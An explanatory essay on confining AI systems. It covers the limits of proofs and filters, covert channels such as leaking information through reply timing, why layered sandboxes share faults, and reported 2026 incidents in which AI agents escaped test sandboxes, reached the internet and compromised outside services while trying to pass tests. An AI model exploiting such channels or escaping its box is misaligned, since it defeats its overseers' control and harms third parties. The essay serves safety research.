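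When a computer checks a proof, it confirms only the theorem as written, so a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. A slightly wrong definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one about something else. For a well-known conjecture, the person may have to read a page of definitions that many mathematicians already use. If the AI has also written the definitions for a new subject, people have to review them as carefully as they would review code.

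They must also trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. This trusted base is far smaller than an operating system, and they can run the proof through a second checker that other people wrote. They should check which assumptions the proof uses, since an extra one could make almost anything provable. Because Lean is also a programming language, a proof file can run code while the computer processes it, so an untrusted proof belongs in a sandbox until the check is finished.

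Even a correct theorem can have large effects. A proof that a widely used encryption method is weak would be as reliable as a proof about finite groups, but far more dangerous to publish. An AI that picks which theorems to prove keeps some influence over what people learn, so it is safest for people to choose the theorem.

Tests give much weaker assurance about a program, because they cover only some of the situations it will meet. They work best when people write them independently of the AI and can say exactly what the program should do. A sorting program is easy to test thoroughly, for example, but nobody has an exact definition of a good recommendation system.

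No check on a computer can settle whether a new molecule or machine will work in the physical world. Trials can establish a lot, but they are slow and miss rare effects. If a drug harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one such case. AI-designed chips are somewhat easier to check because engineers can compare a circuit with an exact specification. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* calls a request for new technology "an incredibly rich channel of influence" when nobody understands the resulting designs.

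Strategic advice is the hardest to check. If a board asks an AI whether to buy a competitor and follows its answer, the directors never learn how the alternative would have turned out. A bad result may be bad luck, and it may take years to arrive. The directors can verify the facts in the AI's report, but the AI can still steer them through its choice of which facts to include. They could ask a different model, or have someone work through the question before reading the AI's answer. Having someone work through it first is probably better, though it gives up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

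## Whether a box can be proved secure

Operators would like the certainty of a computer-checked proof that their box is secure. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that they can never have it. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers have proved strong security properties of real software, and in 2026 AI greatly reduced the work such proofs take.

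### The halting problem

The theorem rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run for ever, and this can be very hard even for a short program. For example, a short program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. Determining whether that program stops is as hard as settling Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

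The halting problem is to find one algorithm that can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual proof that no such algorithm exists starts by assuming that one does, called Halt, and uses it to write a new program, Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not.

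When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops if Halt predicts that it stops, and stops if Halt predicts that it loops. Halt is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker called Harm takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm humans.
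2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and, if that finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is only a calculation. So HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. The result "harmful" means that T halts on I, and "harmless" means that T runs for ever.
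5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. No algorithm can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues give a valid proof that no single algorithm can contain superintelligent machines in every case. To extend their argument from harm to containment, they call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. They also assume that the machine can run any program that a general-purpose computer can.

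*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, whom Alfonseca and colleagues also cite. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. The result therefore isn't specific to superintelligence. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print the word "owl", but programmers routinely write programs that clearly never will.

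### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem covers all programs together, but an operator has to judge only one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify completely. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 19,683 positions and a computer can check them all. Yampolskiy is still pessimistic about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and regards partial safety as no safety when human survival is at stake.

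A later result on a puzzle that Alfonseca and colleagues use as an illustration supports the same point. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. In their 2021 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 five-state machines that nobody had yet proved to run for ever, and suggest that judging a superintelligence must be harder. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining five-state machine in a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains unsolvable.

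Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model, with its billions of parameters, will never give harmful advice, although the theorem doesn't show that such a proof is impossible. Nobody has even defined harm precisely enough to attempt one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume such a definition for the sake of argument, but in practice the lack of one is probably a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

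The theorem is also about predicting harm, whereas most of a box works by blocking actions. Suppose HaltHarm's harmful step is to send an order over the internet, and it runs in a sandbox with no network access. No method can determine in every case whether it will try to send the order, but if it does, the sandbox blocks the connection. The sandbox only has to check each request against a rule when the request arrives, so it doesn't need to predict what the program will do. The proof's third step also assumes isolation, in that a program can run T without affecting anything outside.

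Blocking doesn't help when the harm comes through an approved answer. If HaltHarm's last step is to print bad advice that a company then follows, someone still has to predict the effects of that advice.

Operators can also use a cautious checker, which clears a program only when it can establish that the program is harmless and refuses all others, including those it hasn't settled within an hour. If the checker is sound, it never lets a harmful program through, but it must also refuse infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly refused only a finite number, adding a list of those exceptions would make it a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

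Linux already applies a rule like this. Users can load small programs into its kernel, but only if a built-in verifier first establishes that they will finish and use only the memory they are allowed to. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite until they pass. It has also had bugs that let unsafe programs through, so the rule's protection depends on the verifier working correctly.

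Alfonseca and colleagues concede that computer scientists approach other unsolvable problems with approximate methods, and that the best case for containment is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. The paper's title makes a much stronger claim. Engineers accept small failure rates for bridges and aircraft, but a rate measured on ordinary programs may not hold for an AI that looks for the checker's mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues also doubt that the practical safety of today's software will carry over to a superintelligence.

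They also reject restricting the problem until it becomes solvable. In their view, formal verification works only for very limited programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence would be written in a general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if people want its help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

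The point about the state of the world is strong, because proving that an AI's plan for an epidemic will hurt nobody would require a mathematical description of society. The point about programming languages is weaker, because people have proved a great deal about particular programs written in general languages. Operators can also verify the software that confines the AI without verifying the AI itself.

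### Specification, model and proof in seL4

The best-known example of such software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is an operating system kernel cut down to a few essential jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Researchers in Australia completed seL4's main proof in 2009. Like all formal verification, the proof has three parts.

The specification is an exact statement of what the kernel should do. It might imply, for example, that a program can change a piece of memory only if it has permission. The model is a mathematical description of how the real system behaves, including what each line of the kernel's C code does to the machine's memory. The proof is a series of logical steps showing that the system in the model always meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step.

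The proof covers every sequence of requests that programs could make, including ones no tester would think of. Later proofs established that seL4 can keep one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. These results hold for any program running on the kernel, even a superintelligence, because they concern what the kernel permits. Proving them does not require predicting what a program will try, so it does not require solving the halting problem.

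Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate, the 40 million lines of Linux would need about 920 million lines of proof and 92,000 person-years. The effort would probably grow faster than the amount of code, since parts of a large program affect one another.

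### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change these economics, arguing that writing proofs suits language models unusually well. A model may produce nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Less than a year later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tried this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts Claude's output at a billion lines of proof code, roughly the amount in the crude estimate for Linux.

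The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test enters a library through a small program called an entry point. The expected results of these tests were turned into mathematical statements. For each of 239 entry points, Claude had to prove that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Such an input can hold up to 512 million bits, so there are about 2 to the power of 512 million possible inputs, too many for any amount of testing to cover. Rocq, a proof checker, then checked the proofs.

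EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They apply to programs that run one task at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers use other kinds of processor. The proofs don't show that the libraries have no other bugs or are safe when a program uses them differently. Claude patched bugs it found, so some proofs apply only to the repaired code. Anthropic published the statements Claude couldn't prove and a selection of those it could.

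This kind of proof helps with containment because it rules out memory errors in the code and conditions it covers. Attackers have long used such errors to break through software that is supposed to confine them. But the proof doesn't establish that a library keeps secrets, since a compression library could hide a message in every file it produced and still never crash.

Other projects have proved properties closer to what a box needs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that it keeps the initial exchange of keys secret. That work started from the machine code, as Anthropic and Theorem's did. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another proof from machine code, about a complete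 Linux program for x86, the type of processor in many servers.

When a proof is about a program's machine code, the compiler does not have to be trusted, because the proof covers whatever the compiler put there, even a backdoor like Ken Thompson's. The method also works for programs in any language, because they all end up as instructions for the same processor.

### How a correct proof can coexist with a leak

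A simple filter can limit a boxed AI's answers to "yes" or "no". Its one-line specification requires the output to be one of those two words, whatever the AI writes. The filter sends "yes" if the AI wrote "yes", and "no" otherwise. Both outputs are permitted, which proves that no input can make the filter break the specification.

Each answer should carry at most one bit, but the AI can also choose when to reply. Suppose it can wait any whole number of seconds from 1 to 16, and the recipient has a clock. The AI can then send 2 × 16 = 32 distinguishable replies, so each can carry log₂(32) = 5 bits. The filter leaks even though the proof is correct, because the specification covers the words of a reply but omits its timing.

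The operators can add a clock to the model and require the filter to send every answer exactly 20 seconds after the question. If they prove that the filter meets this new specification, they have ruled out that leak within the model. But the model assumes that a value in memory stays the same until an instruction changes it. In memory chips with the fault that Babcock and colleagues describe, heavy activity in one place can alter values in another. The filter's stored answer could then change to something other than "yes" or "no", even though the proof is still correct. A hardware trojan would make the model wrong in a similar way, and the model would leave out radio emissions entirely.

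In real systems, security proofs have left out ways to leak information, and hardware has behaved differently from its official description. The proof that the seL4 kernel keeps one program from reading another's data doesn't cover timing, so it doesn't rule out Lampson's example of a program that signals by slowing the machine down. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's protected memory. The processors' official description ruled this out, so a correct proof based on it would have missed the flaw.

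The package service at OpenAI shows how easily a specification can permit a leak. The agents left their first notes using the login they all shared, without exploiting a software flaw. An engineer could have proved that the service worked as intended, letting anyone with that login store and fetch files. Only a specification that required the agents to stay isolated from one another would have exposed the problem, and an engineer who thought to include that requirement would probably have given them separate logins.

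### What people still have to trust

Keles objects to the phrase "formally verified software", and recommends naming the properties that someone has verified. Well-known verified systems, including seL4 and a compiler called CompCert, have still had bugs. After a successful proof about a box's software, its trusted base still includes:

- **The specification**, with every definition it uses. It must cover all the channels that matter.
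- **The model** of the processor and of any unverified software underneath, such as Linux.
- **The proof checker** and the computer that runs it.
- **The physical machine**, including its firmware and anything the model leaves out.
- **The installation.** The program on the machine must be the one in the proof, and its settings must match those the proof assumes.
- **The people** who can change any of these, or who act on what comes out.

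The specification and the model can be large. In the Signal project, about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, whereas the proof would take more than 16 years of full-time work. A computer can check the proof, but a person still has to read the 26,000 lines closely. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification and the model becomes the bottleneck.

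Letting an AI write the specification of its own box is risky, because it can leave out a channel it could exploit and the proof will still pass. In AlphaProof Code, an agent drafts specifications with human guidance, and the prover agents can't change the approved version. Having the AI write only the proof is much safer. Kleppmann thinks it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a good checker, though Keles notes that people discussing new proofs in Lean now consider whether a language model could have exploited a flaw in the checker.

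### What a proof can and cannot remove

If the specification, the model of the system and the checker are all right, no AI can break the property that engineers have proved, however intelligent it is. No other part of a box offers this guarantee. Shielding may be too thin, and a gatekeeper may give in to a better argument than anyone foresaw. Such a guarantee is valuable after a year in which AI agents repeatedly found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

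Proofs can cover settings as well as programs, which matters because several of the incidents of 2026 began with an accidental internet connection. Software can check a network's rules and prove that they permit no path from a given machine to the internet. Amazon's cloud business has offered customers this kind of analysis for years. The proof holds only if the rules match the actual network, so someone still has to look for cables or wireless cards that the rules don't account for.

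Nobody is close to proving an entire modern AI system secure, because it includes graphics processors, their control software and a model that nobody can specify. A small output filter built from older, inspectable chips would be a much better target for proof, because its specification could be short enough for several people to read independently.

Such a filter could guarantee the format, length and timing of an answer, but not that the answer is good for the people who follow it. In the battery factory example, a proved filter would deliver the AI's "yes" on time and in the right format, and the company would then spend a billion dollars. The proof could not cover whether spending the money was wise, because no one can write a specification for that.

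## How far these limits weaken the case for sandboxing

Arguments about boxing often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that sandboxing is useless because a capable enough AI will get its way regardless. The second, weaker claim is that operators need other safeguards as well as sandboxing. The third is that sandboxing is worthwhile for some systems and for some time, even if it eventually fails. On these grounds, a filter that can't judge whether a factory is a good investment may still be worth installing.

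The evidence about gatekeepers, hardware, shared services and accepted work supports the claim that a box is not enough on its own. To conclude that a box is useless, one would also have to show that an imperfect box prevents almost no harm, or that it causes harm by making operators overconfident. Overconfidence is a real possibility. If a sandbox stops nine in ten dangerous actions, but operators respond by running ten times as many risky tests, they are no safer than before.

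Something like this trade does happen. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access was now routine. Better safeguards and training had made a failure less likely, while the damage a failure could do kept growing. This suggests that developers use part of any gain in safety to allow wider access, though it doesn't follow that they use all of it.

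### Where the main writers stand

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to calling boxes useless, but their argument about Alice concerns a superintelligence that people want to use for inventions they can't understand, so it isn't a reason to remove the sandbox from a coding agent.

Yampolskiy values confinement for the delay it could provide. His paper *Leakproofing the singularity* proposes a protocol that might postpone the harmful effects of a superintelligence while people benefit from it. Ten extra years would help a great deal if researchers used them to learn how to give an AI acceptable aims, but very little otherwise.

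Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Boxing is a form of capability control. Bostrom treats it as a temporary supplement, because a superintelligence will eventually need acceptable aims unless the plan is to confine it forever.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* uses a similar division, and argues that boxing is worthwhile even if an AI could talk its way out, because a good physical box leaves talking as the only way out. An AI with access to a factory would have many others. The paper prefers crude barriers, since an AI might hack an electronic lock but can't break through a wall without limbs. It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would want an autonomous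 AI to have different values, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. They would probably still disagree about how it should answer a question such as how to reduce poverty, where the best answer depends on values.

The same paper predicted little benefit from further research on physical confinement, because people already had a good idea of how to do it. The escapes of 2026 make that view look too optimistic, at least for computers that run other companies' software.

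Chalmers thought a truly leakproof box would be impossible or pointless, but he still saw a use for confinement early on, when people can study a new system before deciding whether to give it access to their world. The entry on boxing at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, says that long-term boxing of an AGI is unlikely to work but that attempts "may add some degree of safety".

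*The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock and colleagues, makes the practical case for sandboxing. It observes that earlier proposals looked too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, and argues that less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk if developers combined several ordinary mechanisms and didn't rely on any one of them alone.

### What the value of a box depends on

Much of this disagreement is about how capable the confined AI is. A sandbox easily stops a clumsy agent from deleting the wrong folder. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes stricter rules for more intelligent systems. Above some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an AI they don't trust, and above a higher level, staff should handle even its log files and performance figures with great care.

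Operators have to choose the box before they know how able the AI is, so a box only just strong enough for the AI they expect is too weak. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), for example, reports that in August 2026 the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability on its internal scale. OpenAI put work on Astra under its strictest controls and paused many training and testing jobs until staff could move them to more secure systems.

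The AI's aims matter as much as its ability. An AI whose only aim is to finish its task has a reason to attack the box only when the box stops it from finishing. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Operators can make such attacks less likely by setting tasks that the AI can complete honestly. An AI with a lasting aim that conflicts with its operators' would also have a reason to look for weaknesses in the box during easy tasks, and to behave well while anyone was watching, so the box would be less reliable even though its operators needed it more.

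The protection a box gives also depends on how much output people take from it. If they take only a test score, the AI has very little means of influencing them, but if they install thousands of lines of its code every day, they depend mainly on whoever reviews the code. The box still helps, because it makes the approved output the AI's only way to affect anything outside. Code review protects a company much less if the AI can also act directly on the company's servers.

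Finally, a box that is good enough for a week may not be good enough for a decade, because the chance of a leak accumulates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a box has five independent channels (staff, physical emissions, hardware suppliers, software suppliers and accepted work), each with a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious leak. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, in one year and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, over ten years.

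The same box has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak during a one-week test, so it could be suitable for examining a new model even if it is a poor place to keep one permanently. Closing four of the five channels completely would cut the ten-year figure to 18 per cent, which is a large improvement but still well short of permanent containment.

### Why layers help less than they seem to

Each added channel increases the risk, since any one of them may be enough for a leak, but layers of confinement reduce it because an escape has to get through all of them. Suppose a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network filter each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³), a hundredth as often as any one layer alone.

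Now suppose that in 2 per cent of cases a shared fault defeats all three layers. The chance of total failure becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent, which is about 21 times what it would be without the shared fault. A fourth layer of the same quality would barely change this, because the shared fault alone contributes 2 percentage points. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce the total to about 1.1 per cent. Operators in this position gain more by finding out what their layers have in common than by adding another one.

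Layers can share a fault because they share a supplier. The sandbox, the virtual machine and the filter may use the same library, run on the same model of processor or come from one contractor who misunderstood the instructions. An administrator who can change all three is also a common point of failure. These links are easy to miss because each layer can look sound when inspected separately.

An AI that searches for weaknesses breaks the independence assumption differently. It can try many things, learn from each failure and attack when several layers happen to be weak, so a 10 per cent failure rate may be accurate only for faults that occur by chance. What the AI learns while defeating one layer may also help it defeat the next.

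Suppose a box has three layers, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of beating a layer on each try, gets 20 tries at each, and keeps whatever it gains. Its chance of beating a single layer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, and its chance of beating all three is about 68 per cent. But if staff notice every partial success and reset the box, the AI has to get through all three layers in one go, and 20 such attempts give it only about a 2 per cent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰). The layers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from detection.

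*The AGI Containment Problem* recommends the same combination, with the detectors in the outer layers, where the AI has more trouble finding and disabling them. Developers could then shut the AI down before it builds on its progress. The paper also warns that some outputs could bypass several layers at once. If an engineer runs the AI's code on an ordinary office computer, for example, the number of layers around the sandbox makes no difference.

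In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and asks for overlapping, independent controls. It says agents would then have to get around all the controls simultaneously, but this is true only if they can't keep one success while they work on the next. In the incident, the agents used their message board to do that.

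### What Anthropic and OpenAI committed to after the incidents

In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that in its tests it "had been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own. When the tests resumed, the company asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows itself:

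- By default, hacking tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the tests begin, the model tries to escape under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions forbid the model to use the internet. They don't merely tell it that it has no access.
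- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and testers end any run that goes outside its permitted scope.

Changing the wording takes little effort and addresses one of the ways the earlier tests went wrong. An instruction not to use the internet is safer than a statement that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if somebody has connected the machine by mistake, whereas the false statement gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of a simulation.

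Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. The review did find that models had used several misconfigurations, though none of these had compromised anything outside the sandbox. Tests that need internet access can still have it if Anthropic and the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

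OpenAI's August post addresses the problem of shared faults by requiring the company's networks to be arranged so that one compromised job or supporting service can't, by itself, open a path to the internet. The technical report sets a stricter rule for high-risk jobs, which may not reach the live internet even through another service. It also describes controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, and tools for shutting down whole groups of tests quickly.

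Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that, even after these measures, experimental models again got past an internet block and reached outside services. OpenAI suspended the training of its advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October. The company had only begun to introduce its new controls in August, so the models may have escaped through a gap that the new design was supposed to close.

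OpenAI then moved closer to the sealed room described in the early papers. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the company's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. A model can look things up in the copy but can't use it to log in to another company's servers. The copy does nothing to meet Chalmers's other condition for a leakproof box, which was to keep the model ignorant of people.

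OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Babcock and colleagues had suggested a similar exercise in 2016, with a security researcher in the AI's position. The findings are a reason to be cautious about any single barrier, but a company is much better off learning of such flaws in a planned exercise than from another company's incident report.

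Both companies now describe isolation as one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, calls for sandboxing at the research stage, then adds alignment tests and monitoring when staff start to use a model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) says the lesson of July was that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Anthropic's September assessment calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense", and says that Claude should behave properly when the other layers fail.

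OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that had encouraged OpenAI's agents to get around obstacles. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI. The requirement could at least make developers write down which layers are supposed to be independent, and why.

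### The price of isolation

The economic objection to boxing is that developers connect their systems because isolation is expensive and slows their work, and will keep doing so whatever safety researchers recommend. OpenAI reports that its 2026 measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so a company that spends $10 million on running them needs about another $2 million to monitor them.

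Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before the July disclosures, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features. But that effort missed the tests run by outside firms.

Confining an AI also means giving up some of the work it could otherwise do. Anthropic argued in May that as agents take on the work of a person or a whole team, the benefits lost by not using them weigh heavily in favor of adoption, provided that developers can make the products safe. This argument gets stronger as models improve, but containment also gets harder.

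A company may lose money by isolating an AI even when the benefit to society far exceeds the cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that isolation costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. It then prevents $50 million of expected damage a year. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, it saves an expected $5 million, which is less than it spends on isolation. In July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems as well as OpenAI's own, so some of the harm fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests. The pauses and rebuilding that followed made weak isolation expensive for OpenAI too, and legal liability could give companies more reason to isolate their AIs.

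A laboratory that boxes its AI protects the world only from its own system. A rival may leave an equally capable one unconfined, and the careful laboratory may fall behind. In an online discussion of AI safety, one critic argues that this is a much better objection to oracle AI than the familiar claim that nobody can box something smarter than themselves, and complains that the main papers hardly discuss it. Another participant replies that serious researchers on oracles already know this, and that they hope a boxed AI would help a careful project reach a safe position before careless ones catch up.

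That hope depends on people using the AI's work on a large scale, and a box can't close that channel of influence. It also requires everyone else to trust the project that gets ahead. Boxing is still useful despite the objection, because preventing one accident is valuable even if others remain possible. But the objection does mean that one developer's restraint is worth less than an arrangement that covers all the leading developers.

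Both companies have called for such an arrangement. Anthropic says a company can slow down on its own, but pacing the whole field requires coordination with governments and competitors. It wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for this as soon as possible. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by the leading laboratories with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. Both proposals depend on the cooperation of others, and neither company's isolation rules bind its competitors.

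Reducing the time and money containment takes would help with both objections. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that researchers adapt existing sandboxes and virtual machines to common machine-learning software, and publish the settings that make them secure. Developers who wouldn't give up a month of training might still install a free package that works.

### Whether dismissing boxing did harm

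Some participants in the debate think the case against boxing was so persuasive that it did damage. In their account, Yudkowsky argued from the early 2000s that a box wouldn't hold a superintelligence, and technologists who had been relying on boxes gave up on them. Companies later connected their chatbots to the internet with little hesitation. These critics object to treating any flaw in a precaution as a reason to do without it, though they may agree that a superintelligence could get out. They think a strong campaign for boxing might have delayed internet access for chatbots by a year or two.

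One critic proposed a compromise. Developers would train an AI on data without information about people or computers, run it in a simulation, and sell only harmless products such as games after checking them. Researchers could study the AI and wipe its memory as often as they liked. People working on AI safety objected that the plan would fail for the most extreme superintelligence, and the critic replied that it might still give people more time to solve the alignment problem. Another participant doubted that the AI could make anything people wanted without knowing about people, or that the data could hide the fact that people exist.

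The complaint about neglect has some support. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues knew of no research into the most effective forms of containment that ordinary projects could afford, because earlier work had concentrated on heavy measures. They also warned that secure software takes years to mature and that developers should start early. Ten years later, a leading laboratory was relying on a single layer of containment in its hacking tests.

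It is much harder to show that the dismissal of boxing caused this. Companies had strong commercial reasons to connect their models anyway, and one critic concedes that OpenAI and others would probably have resisted confinement. The critics don't identify a developer who dropped a precaution because of Yudkowsky's argument. Babcock and colleagues had also called for boxing in print, contrary to one critic's suggestion that nobody had.

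The critics have a stronger case about the reasoning. Even if no box will hold a superintelligence, that is a poor reason to leave a weaker model connected to the internet. Anthropic says the weaker models in its incidents would have stayed inside if the isolation had worked.
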